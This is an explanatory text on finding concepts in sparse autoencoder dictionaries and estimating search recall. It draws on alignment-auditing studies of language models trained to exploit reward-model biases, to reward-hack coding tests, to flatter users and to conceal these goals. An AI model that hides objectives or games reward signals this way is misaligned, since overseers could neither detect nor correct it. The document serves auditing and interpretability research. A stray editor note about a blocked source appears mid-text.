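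Some of what affects the answer may be in the reconstruction error, where there is no latent to find. Marks and colleagues compute a separate attribution for this error. In their dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the error made up 1 to 15 percent of the activation variance.

The team looked for circuits, which are small sets of latents and reconstruction errors that together explain a behaviour. For choosing the right form of a verb, fewer than 100 latents and errors explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 individual neurons to explain half of it. But when the team removed the errors in the main activations between layers, performance fell sharply, and adding more latents could not fully restore it.

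Ameisen and colleagues measured the share of influence in their graphs that runs from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error. With 10 million latents in an 18-layer model, this share averaged 61 percent. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for partial explanations, was 80 percent.

Some cases are much worse than the average. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, disguising the request with odd capitalisation and scrambled words. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal because almost everything in the graph on the disguised words was reconstruction error. The model must have recognised something about the request, but we can't tell from this search whether the dictionary has a latent for it that was inactive on such unusual text.

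Even when attribution correctly identifies a relevant latent, a reader could miss it, because the full graphs are too large to read and the team keeps only the most influential parts. In one example about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 items, and the resulting graph scored 0.70 on the lenient measure. A looser setting kept 236 items and raised the score to 0.87.

### Behaviours that have to occur first

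Attribution also needs an example of the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model trained on inaccurate health information that sometimes gave malicious answers on other subjects. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one malicious and one acceptable for the same prompt, and ranked latents by the difference in attribution. For a second model, which sometimes agreed with users when it shouldn't, they used 148 pairs.

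In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by difference in activation. The average effect was also larger. The same latent ranked first by attribution in both models, although the two behaviours seem quite different. These results favour attribution, but the two rankings also used different data. The activation ranking compared the misbehaving model with a separate well-behaved one, while attribution compared good and bad answers from a single model.

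Collecting the answers may be difficult if the behaviour is rare. If it occurs in one answer out of 1,000, finding 35 examples takes about 35,000 attempts. A behaviour that depends on a secret phrase might never occur in testing. The researcher could write the bad answer and have the model process it, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using the model's own answers. Otherwise, attribution may find latents that would make someone else's text more likely rather than those that caused the model's behaviour.

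### Detecting a word and producing it

A latent can detect a concept well but be poor at making the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures these two abilities separately, using the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most.

The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are also among those 20. For the output score, the team amplifies the latent strongly while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and calculate

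P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, V is the size of the vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it. A score near 1 means that the model has become almost certain to say one of the words the latent promotes.

One latent for Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it a little had no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

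The team measured 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Most scored near zero on at least one measure, and only a few scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both. A search for latents active on a word will therefore often return different results from a search for latents that make the model output that word.

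Attribution could still find a latent that has a low output score. The test uses one neutral phrase, but a latent for "primary" could strongly affect an answer about schools by influencing later layers. The scores also depend on individual words, so they may be less informative for behaviours such as an evasive tone.

Arad and colleagues then removed latents with low output scores and repeated the steering benchmark of Wu and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B.

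| Latents used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, in the new team's own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered scores were about three times as high as the published ones. But the team's own run without the filter also scored higher than the published results, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the language model that graded the answers was inconsistent. Compared with that run, filtering raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and only 21 percent at layer 31.

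The filter also makes the task easier. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one latent, so removing a latent removes its concept from the average. The improvement shows that the output score can identify latents that steer well, but not that the dictionary has a good steering latent for each removed concept.

### Looking near the top latents

The latents with the highest scores are not always the most effective for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) examined four ways of ranking latents for steering, all based on differences in activity between contrasting texts rather than on attribution. Adding more latents from the top of each list improved steering at first, but the gains soon levelled off or reversed.

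The team also kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with a random choice from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets worked better than the original top 100. The best of 32 similar sets would probably beat the original by luck, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. But the team also found latents far down the lists with directions close to that of a probe for the target behaviour. The team suggests that the SAE had split a concept into several latents, only some of which ranked highly.

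Their method therefore adds latents whose directions are similar to those of the top latents, and gives the closest ones more weight. This improved the success rate in all 24 comparisons (two models, three tasks and four rankings), by a median of about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, was in making Llama 2 7B less toxic.

Similarity seems to matter more than the number of latents. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was 68.6 percent with the original list, 66.2 percent with ten times as many latents, and 70.2 percent with similar latents. However, the main results for what appears to be the same model, task and ranking show almost no gain, from 73.77 to 73.79 percent.

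A similar direction doesn't guarantee a similar meaning. The neighbours of a latent labelled as expressing anger had labels about profanity and negative reactions, with cosine similarities of about 0.2. But a latent about differing values in relationships had a neighbour about coding errors, with a higher similarity of 0.44. Either the two latents are unrelated or at least one label is wrong. Checking the neighbours of a latent found by attribution is still worthwhile, especially since some may have had zero attribution only because they were inactive on the prompt.

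### What the model used and what the dictionary contains

Attribution is best suited to finding which latents a model used for a particular output. Marks and colleagues showed its usefulness on a classifier that sorted biographies into professors and nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by relying on gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 62 percent of the time and their gender 87 percent of the time.

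The team used attribution to find 67 latents that contributed to the classifier's answers, without searching specifically for gender. They read each latent's examples and the words it promoted, and judged that 55 were irrelevant to the profession. Many of these promoted language associated with women. After the team switched off all 55, the answers matched the profession 88.5 percent of the time and the gender 54 percent, close to chance.

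The search found the gender latents because the classifier relied on them. If the classifier had not used gender, those latents would have scored near zero, even though they would still have been in the dictionary.

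## One hidden concept under six rankings

Search methods are hard to compare because most studies differ in model, dictionary and concept as well as in ranking. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It describes an auditing game at Anthropic in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Afterwards, the researchers ranked the million latents of one dictionary in six ways to see which rankings brought up the concept behind that goal.

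### The model and its secret

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that imitates how human judges score answers. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, a chatbot with information about them could exploit them.

The Anthropic researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even for dishes where it doesn't belong. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented the mistakes as real findings, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, and new ones that it read about only during testing. These behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly give them high scores, so the team concluded that the model had a general tendency to do whatever it believes will score highly. The researchers then trained it not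 to admit this tendency.

The concept to find was therefore "reward-model bias", the idea that reward models make these mistakes. A latent for chocolate in recipes would explain only one of the 52 behaviours.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. Three had access to training data that included some of the invented documents, and they identified the goal, while the fourth had no training data and failed. Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the documents. A latent could lead directly to them because its max-activating examples came from the training data. Opening the latent for reward-model bias would show passages describing the supposed mistakes.

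### A successful search that was nearly a miss

The fastest team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI model "with potentially concerning behaviors", ranked the latents by activation, and read their examples until finding one about reward-model bias.

Finding the right latent meant reading almost 200, because the researcher ranked them by their activation on the full stop. The right latent ranked much higher on the word "behaviors". Reading 200 latents in 90 minutes leaves less than half a minute for each. A reader who took more care over each one might have stopped at 100 and concluded that the dictionary had no such latent.

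An invented example shows how a single token can change the order so much. The table gives the activations of four latents on parts of a similar sentence.

| Latent | "model" | "concerning" | "behaviors" | Full stop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model bias | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Ends of sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Warnings | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Plural nouns | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

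The latent for reward-model bias ranks third on the full stop, second on "behaviors" and first by the sum. In a real dictionary, many latents respond to punctuation, sentence endings and the general topic, so the same latent can easily rank 200th on the full stop.

### Two ways to rank by activation, four by effect

After the game, the researchers compared six rankings on six prompts. Two used activation, either on one chosen token or summed over all tokens, and the other four used steering effects.

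A steering effect measures how much more or less likely an output becomes when a researcher turns a latent up or down. For a recipe with unexpected chocolate, the output might be the word "chocolate". Unlike gradient attribution, steering changes the latent and runs the model again. The researchers produced four rankings by using either a small or a large change and sorting latents by either the signed effect or its absolute value. Sorting by the signed effect puts latents that promote the output first, while sorting by absolute value also places those that strongly suppress it near the top.

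The table counts the prompts for which a latent for reward-model bias was among the top 100.

| Ranking | Successful prompts, out of six |
|---|---|
| Activation on one token | 2 |
| Activation summed over tokens | 6 |
| Signed steering effect, small change | 3 |
| Signed steering effect, large change | 3 |
| Absolute steering effect, small change | 3 |
| Absolute steering effect, large change | 6 |

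All six rankings searched the same dictionary, and for each prompt at least two of them put a relevant latent on the shortlist. Every failure in this table is therefore a ranking that missed a latent the dictionary contains. A searcher who ranked latents only by their activation on one token would have found no relevant latent for four of the prompts, and might have concluded that the dictionary lacked the concept.

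Even the worst ranking was far better than chance. A random shortlist of 100 would include any particular latent only once in 10,000 attempts.

### Why the sum did better

Summing favours latents that stay active over many tokens, so it works better for a concept that is relevant to a whole answer, such as the model's reason for adding chocolate, than for one that appears in a single word. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI similarly found latents for sarcasm and a toxic persona by averaging activations.

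But summing can hide a latent that is active on only a few tokens, as in the earlier example of non-apologies and business language. It therefore isn't the right default for every search, but the auditing results suggest trying it when the searcher can't say which word should activate the latent.

The evidence for summing is also weaker than it may appear from six successes against two. The two rankings gave different results on only four prompts. If they were equally good, one of them would still do better on all four one time in eight. All six prompts involve the same model and the same concept, so they are not six independent tests of how well a ranking works.

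### Why size and sign both mattered

A small change to a latent can underestimate its effect for the same reason a gradient can. The table uses the earlier invented example of saturation to show how far the model's preference for "No" falls when a researcher weakens or removes each of two latents.

| Change | Evasive apologies | Short negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the activation by 10 percent | 0.07 | 0.10 |
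| Remove the latent | 4.31 | 1.00 |

The small change ranks the latent for short answers first, but completely removing the latent for evasive apologies has more than four times the effect of removing the one for short answers. Large changes, however, can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. A latent may then have a large effect simply because changing it disrupts the answer.

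A signed ranking can hide a relevant latent whose effect is the opposite of what the searcher expects. A searcher would probably expect a latent for reward-model bias to make chocolate more likely. If amplifying it makes chocolate less likely, a signed ranking puts it near the bottom, where the searcher is unlikely to see it. Contrast sets have a similar problem when the relevant latents become weaker, as did the safety latents that Vetter and colleagues found.

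Taking absolute values doesn't always help. Suppose 90 latents promote an output more strongly than the right latent does, and another 50 suppress the output more strongly than the right latent promotes it. The right latent ranks 91st by signed effect but 141st by absolute effect, so it makes a shortlist of 100 only under the signed ranking.

In the auditing experiment, steering with a small change and ranking latents by signed effects succeeded on three of the six prompts. Making the change larger or using absolute values still gave three successes when done alone, but doing both gave six. However, the researchers tuned these settings after the game, when they already knew which latents they wanted to find. A searcher without that knowledge could not have checked which of the four steering rankings to trust. The best ranking also gave a different result from each of the others on only three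 prompts. If two rankings were equally good, three differences would all favour the same one a quarter of the time.

Attribution and steering require an example of the behaviour, but ranking by activation doesn't, so the fastest team could start from a sentence about concerning behaviour in general.

### How much the prompt gave away

The fastest team's prompt may have worked simply because it was about an AI model with worrying behaviour, as were the invented documents. To test this, Marks and colleagues ran a semantic search of the training data, using the same sentence as the query. The search found the documents equally well, even though it didn't use the audited model.

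The latent might just respond to text about AI systems behaving badly, so its activation on that sentence is weak evidence that the search uncovered something the model was hiding.

An omelette recipe with chocolate is a better test because its wording does not reveal a connection to reward models. When the researchers used it as the query, the semantic search returned more recipes and nothing about reward models. But when they ranked the latents active while the model wrote the recipe, they found some for reward-model bias alongside those for cooking. Turning the bias latents on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear.

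The two prompts also suit different searchers. Someone who already suspects a problem with the model's training can write a sentence about it and may not need a dictionary. If the searcher has noticed only the chocolate, they have to start from the recipe, where the latents for reward-model bias are ranked against many latents for food.

### The same concept in other dictionaries

The 90-minute search and the comparison of six rankings used different dictionaries, because the researchers trained a new one after the game, so the rank of almost 200 can't be compared directly with the later results. The training text for both dictionaries included the invented documents, which made it easier for the dictionaries to learn a latent for the concept.

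Later work suggests that this advantage was important. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) had AI agents play the same game with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and inspecting its latents. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. Semantic search and interpretability tools were both key to winning. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that those agents failed when their dictionary was trained on text without the invented documents.

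Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested new agents with a dictionary trained only on general text. In their reports, the agents cited latents for single behaviours, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. Access to the dictionary didn't reliably help the agents identify the goal.

That search was probably correct to find nothing, since the concept seems to have been in the model but not in the dictionary, or at least not in one clear latent. Another method suggests that the model represented the concept at the same layer. The team trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions. This training also used only general text, yet the descriptions mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the invented study. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the describing model started as a copy of the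 audited one, and its descriptions may reflect what it had already learned from the documents rather than what was in the activations.

The choice of layer also mattered. The dictionary and the describing model both used a layer just before the middle of the model. When the team trained a describing model for a layer two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned individual behaviours but not reward models. A searcher who chose that layer might find the chocolate latent but miss the concept of reward models, which connects it to the other behaviours.

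Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that a dictionary trained without the documents can still contain something useful. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a similar hidden goal and used Goodfire's existing dictionary. They summed each latent's activation on the marker that introduces the model's answer, over all prompts in one of their training sets, and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals.

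One of these, latent 30277, was active where the model exploited the supposed mistakes. It responded to unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations, encouragement to vote and country populations given in brackets. It was also active on the invented documents, including mentions of the study they described.

In the original Llama model, however, the same latent responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and to text about machine learning. A label based on those examples would probably mention chemistry or technology, so a search for "reward model" would miss it. Even someone who found the latent in the top 20 could dismiss it after reading the examples from the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the hidden goal when they recognised the latent's role from what activated it in the retrained model. They did not run a blind game and are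 unsure whether the latent would have helped an auditor who didn't know the goal.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.

In the note on S1, the researcher reports that the tool blocked the auditing-game paper as "not to be used" and asks you to confirm that the copy from another address may be used. I found no confirmation, so I did not use S1. The section is therefore shorter than you asked and lacks the prompt-by-prompt table of ranks, the exact steering-effect formula and the recount for a shortlist of 20. If you confirm that S1 may be used, I can add them.

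The success counts at 100, the "almost 200 latents" detail and the caveats about tuning and retraining come from your brief and have no source marker.

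## Measuring how much a search misses

The auditing experiment compared six rankings on a single concept. It can't tell a searcher what share of all the concepts in a dictionary a given search would find. That share is the search recall:

search recall = concepts found / concepts the dictionary contains

Both numbers depend on choices that the searcher has to state. Suppose a dictionary has a good single latent for 40 of the 100 concepts on a researcher's list, and a good set of latents for another 30. A search that finds 30 of the first 40 and none of the others has a recall of 75 percent if only single latents count, but 43 percent (30 of 70) if sets count too.

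Recall depends just as much on the length of the shortlist. In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, a shortlist of 100 latents included four of the ten with the strongest effects among those the team tested, and a shortlist of 300 included seven.

Search recall differs from a latent's own recall, which is the share of a concept's texts on which the latent is active. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calculates this recall for every latent in a dictionary. A latent's recall does not determine whether a search finds it. A search that ranks a latent 400th misses it even if the latent is active on 95 percent of non-apologies, while the first result may be active on only half of them.

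### Lawyers who thought they had 75 percent

People can be very poor judges of how much their own searches miss. The classic evidence is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), which studied two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit with almost 40,000 documents in an IBM full-text search system.

The lawyers wrote requests, and two paralegals turned them into queries. The lawyers said they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. Each search went on, often through several revisions, until the lawyer stated in writing that it had reached that level. Over 40 requests, the searches had actually found an average of 20 percent of the relevant documents.

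To measure this, Blair and Maron picked parts of the collection likely to hold missed documents, drew random samples from them, and had the lawyers judge the samples without knowing where they came from. The estimate left out relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so 20 percent is an upper limit.

The lawyers had no easy way to notice that their searches were missing relevant documents, because they never saw those documents and, on average, 79 percent of the ones they received were relevant. Many of the missed documents used different words. People who criticised the accident at the centre of the case called it an "accident", while those who might be to blame tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Documents about "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers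 traced these names for more than 40 hours and stopped only because they ran out of time.

A researcher searching a dictionary can be overconfident for the same reason the lawyers were. Finding convincing latents for 30 of 40 concepts doesn't show whether the other ten are in the dictionary. The 20 percent figure doesn't apply to dictionaries, though, because the lawyers needed most of the documents on each issue, whereas someone looking for a latent often needs only one good match.

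The collection's size made the problem worse. Earlier tests with more favourable results had used collections of a few hundred documents. In a large collection, a single word returns too many results, so searchers add more required words, and each one excludes some relevant documents. In an example from Blair and Maron, a searcher has a 60 percent chance of using a certain word and a relevant document has a 70 percent chance of containing it, so the search has a 42 percent chance of finding that document. Requiring a second word, with chances of 50 and 60 percent, lowers this to about 13 percent. Salton (1986), discussing the study, lists ways to broaden a query instead, such as cutting off word endings and adding synonyms.

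Recall measured on a small dictionary can be much too high an estimate for a large one. If one label in a thousand mentions apologies, a dictionary of 16 thousand latents has about 16 such labels and a dictionary of a million has about 1,000. A searcher who opens up to 50 of the matching latents reads all of them in the small dictionary but only 5 percent in the large one.

### Known-concept panels

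Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Measuring the recall of a dictionary search should be easier, because a program can test every latent on labelled texts.

A researcher can then build a known-concept panel, a list of concepts that the dictionary contains under a stated test. The researcher collects labelled texts for, say, 200 concepts and keeps those for which some latent reaches an F1 score of 0.8. Someone who hasn't seen the matches then searches for each remaining concept. If 60 concepts pass and the searcher finds a matching latent in the top 20 results for 33 of them, recall at 20 is 55 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

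The researcher has to choose the panel's concepts using different evidence from the search. If the researcher picks concepts because a latent separates two groups of texts, a contrast search on the same texts will find nearly all of them. That panel could fairly test a label search, but testing the contrast search would require new texts, preferably from another source. Any panel chosen this way leaves out concepts that are in the dictionary but that the researcher's texts didn't reveal.

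Existing benchmarks provide much of what is needed to measure this. For each labelled concept, Karvonen and colleagues rank latents by the difference in mean activation and train a classifier on the top one, two or five. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a newer version of this test, with 113 datasets, on a Gemma Scope dictionary of 65 thousand latents. The classifiers averaged 76.3 percent accuracy with one latent and 80.0 percent with five, and repeated runs differed by a fraction of a percentage point.

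These results are stable, but they don't measure search recall. When the chosen latent is only 76 percent accurate, the ranking may have missed a better one, or the dictionary may not contain one. Telling these cases apart requires a separate check of every latent.

Klotz and colleagues made such a check in their study of image models. They used photographs of birds that people had annotated for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes with labeled objects. For each concept, their matching program checked every latent in a dictionary of 128 to 4,096 latents and selected at most three.

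All the dictionaries scored well below a probe trained directly on the image model's activations, so individual latents captured only part of the information about these concepts. Latents matched objects better than bird attributes, which the team thinks is because the object categories were fewer and more distinct.

The team also scored how the matched latents responded to edited images. Suppose an editing program changes the breast from solid to spotted in 100 bird images. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 60 cases and those for "solid" switch off in 30, the score is 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9, out of a maximum of 2. Larger dictionaries gave better matches but weaker responses to the edits, and on the bird images this conflict was clearest in TopK SAEs. A panel based on annotations alone could therefore include a concept whose latents only track something that usually appears with it.

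The study's program compared every latent with the annotations, so it measured which concepts the dictionary contained, not how many of them a search would find. A later test of search could use the program's matches as its list of contained concepts. That list would be only as accurate as the annotations, and it would omit any concept the annotators had no category for.

### Planting features in artificial data

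Another way to know which features a search should find is to generate the activations from known features. In the standard version of *SynthSAEBench*, each artificial activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from 16,384 features. The directions overlap because they share a space of only 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features form trees, in which a specific feature can be present only when its more general parent is. Some features are present in up to 40 percent of samples and others in about one in 2,000.

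After training an SAE on this data, researchers can compare each latent's direction with the true feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with features so that the total similarity is as high as possible. To measure search recall, researchers could keep only the features with a close match, give a ranking method 50 samples with each feature and 50 without, and count how often the matching latent ranks in the top ten. They could also deliberately mislabel some samples to see how quickly recall falls.

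Chanin ran a related test with SAEs of 4,096 latents, assuming that they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. For each feature tested, a program used about 1,000 correctly labelled samples to choose latents and train a classifier on them. With 16 latents, the classifiers for nearly every trained SAE were more than 99 percent accurate on these common features, but the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched features was only 0.56 to 0.79.

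A data-based ranking can work very well with perfect labels and plenty of examples. But a classifier on 16 latents is a lenient test, and people searching for a feature rarely have a thousand clean examples.

The assumption that common features end up in the dictionary also needs checking. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 features and trained SAEs with the same number of latents. Three of the SAE designs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A search of those dictionaries should find almost none of them either, and counting the absent features as misses would make a good search method look useless.

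Artificial features have no names or example passages, so this approach can test a ranking but not a label search or a person's ability to recognise the right latent. Chanin left automated labels out of this part of the audit for this reason.

### Planting behaviours in language models

Training a real language model to have a hidden behaviour tests the whole search, including recognition. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess.

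An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
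| Batches of answers that start with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

An SAE dictionary gave little benefit on any type of model, although it helped in particular cases. For one version of a model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, which returned latents about AI governance and criticism of government. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

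These success rates don't measure search recall. The Goodfire dictionary was made for the original Llama model, so it may have no latent for some of the planted behaviours. The agent also couldn't choose what to search. The tool took the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 fixed prompts, and a language model then removed latents that seemed low-level and any positions where the latents had no common theme. Either step could have excluded the right latent.

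Sometimes an agent saw a relevant latent but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. The agents saw latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

The success rates of these stages multiply. Suppose the dictionary contains 80 percent of the behaviours, the shortlist includes 75 percent of those, and the agent recognises half of the ones on the shortlist. Search recall is then 37.5 percent of the behaviours in the dictionary, which is 30 percent of all the behaviours. The agent may identify others by chatting, which would raise its overall success rate.

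To separate these stages, Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the tools' output to a language model that already knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to that behaviour. This is closer to measuring whether the shortlist contains useful evidence, but it can't show whether a missing latent was absent from the dictionary or just ranked too low.

The results also depend on how the researchers plant a behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which were trained on example conversations and trained more strongly not to confess. On average, tools that use the model's internals helped the agent with the easiest group and slightly reduced its success with the hardest.

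Naturally occurring behaviours may be harder to find than planted ones. The team notes that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which could make planted behaviours unusually visible. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits of interpretability tools in tests with planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives a similar warning about its own result, in which an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours through conversation alone.

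Better tools may help, but progress so far is limited. *AuditBench* found that activation oracles, language models that describe another model's activations in words, were among the more useful internal tools. But a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that they don't give interpretability agents clear gains.

### Estimating misses from overlap

A searcher without a panel or planted concepts can compare two searches. Biologists count animals in the same way, using a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably missed few of the fish in the lake.

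Suppose a researcher has a long list of concepts. A label search finds 30 of them in the dictionary, a contrast search finds 24, and 18 are in both groups. The contrast search therefore found 18 of the 30 concepts that the label search had found, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of everything the dictionary contains, its 24 finds imply a total of 24/0.6 = 40. In general,

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of finds, m is the number in common, and N is the estimated number of contained concepts. Here 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the two searches found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different concepts, so they seem to have missed only four.

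Even if the method's assumptions hold, this estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small. The standard error is about three concepts, so the true total could easily be 45.

The most important assumption is that one search is no more likely to find a concept if the other has found it. Suppose the dictionary contains 80 concepts from the list, but 40 of them are too abstract for either search to find. Among the other 40, one search finds 30 and the other finds 24, with 18 in common, as before. The estimate is still 40, so the 36 concepts found appear to be 90 percent of the total when they are actually 45 percent.

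The estimate can be too low even when both searches find some of the hard concepts. Suppose each search finds 90 percent of 20 easy concepts and 20 percent of 60 hard ones. Each search then finds 30 concepts, with about 18.6 in common, so the formula gives 48 concepts instead of 80. Any difference in difficulty that affects both searches in the same direction makes the estimate N too low.

In practice, two searches are likely to share blind spots. Searching labels and reading max-activating examples often depend on the same passages, so both can miss a latent whose strongest examples are misleading. A second searcher also offers little protection if both people start from the same word, such as "accident", and miss the same alternatives. The second searcher's recall may also be low. When Blair and Maron had a lawyer repeat five of the paralegals' searches, the lawyer's average recall was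 15 percent, compared with 11 percent for the paralegals, which wasn't a significant difference.

Other errors raise the estimate. If four finds in each search are false matches and none of them overlap, the correct counts are 26 and 20 with 18 in common, which gives a total of 29 instead of 40. Two searches that tend to find different kinds of concept will also overlap less than chance predicts, which makes N too high. The researcher should therefore verify every match before using the formula, and choose searches that depend on different evidence. Even then, the overlap gives no information about concepts that neither search could find.

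### Recall on abstract concepts

All three approaches work best for concepts that are easy to name and label. SAE benchmarks test for concepts such as the language of a text or a person's profession. A researcher can collect thousands of examples of these, and most people would describe them in similar words. The concepts that matter most in an audit, such as evasiveness or a hidden aim, have less clear boundaries and fewer distinctive words.

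High recall on concepts tied to particular words is weak evidence of high recall on abstract ones. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, counting words was enough to identify most concepts, so a search could do well without finding anything abstract. Klotz and colleagues found better matches for objects than for bird attributes, which suggests that whether a dictionary contains a concept at all also depends on the type of concept.

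Average recall can hide poor results on abstract concepts. Suppose a panel has 80 easy concepts, of which a search finds 72, and 20 abstract ones, of which it finds 6. Its recall is 78 percent overall but only 30 percent for abstract concepts. The lower figure is the better estimate for someone looking for an abstract concept such as non-apologies.

A better panel for that search would include concepts such as sarcasm, flattery and understatement, with texts that people have labelled carefully. OpenAI's search found latents for some concepts like these. But a panel can include an abstract concept only after some method has found its latent, so it will still leave out the hardest cases and make recall look too high.

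Panels of abstract concepts also tend to be small. If a search finds 6 of 20 concepts, its true recall could plausibly be from about 12 to 54 percent. Narrowing that range to 10 points on either side of the estimate would take about 80 concepts, each with its own labelled texts and a confirmed latent.

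## From an empty search to a claim of absence

Recall matters most when a search finds nothing and someone wants to conclude that the model lacks the concept. Researchers wanted to draw such conclusions before they had large dictionaries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks pack many concepts into few neurons, describes the goal of being able to say that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. It proposes listing every feature in the model, because a complete list would help to show that certain mechanisms don't exist.

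An empty search of one dictionary is a much weaker starting point. Getting from there to a claim about the model takes four premises:

1. If the model represents the concept, the dictionary contains it.
2. If the dictionary contains the concept, the search puts a matching latent on the shortlist.
3. If a matching latent is on the shortlist, the person inspecting it recognises the match.
4. The person recognised no match.

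Therefore, the model does not represent the concept.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The only premise the searcher has observed is that nobody recognised a match. The rest are generalisations that hold for some concepts but not others.

### Whether the dictionary contains what the model represents

Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them.

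The figure of 60 percent for boroughs also came from a search. For each concept, the team took the five most active latents on the last token of a prompt that named it. Sonnet wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. A concept would have counted as absent if its latent ranked below fifth or had a vague label, so the dictionary may cover more than 60 percent of the boroughs.

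A faulty search is a less likely explanation for the team's results on word frequency. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept if the concept occurred at least about once per N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

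Artificial data show a similar pattern. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* planted features with realistically uneven frequencies. TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent of them, while three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

A searcher can defend the premise by estimating how common a concept is and choosing a dictionary large enough to include it. This works for a word with one main meaning, such as "helium", but is much less useful for non-apologies, because nobody can count them by searching for a string.

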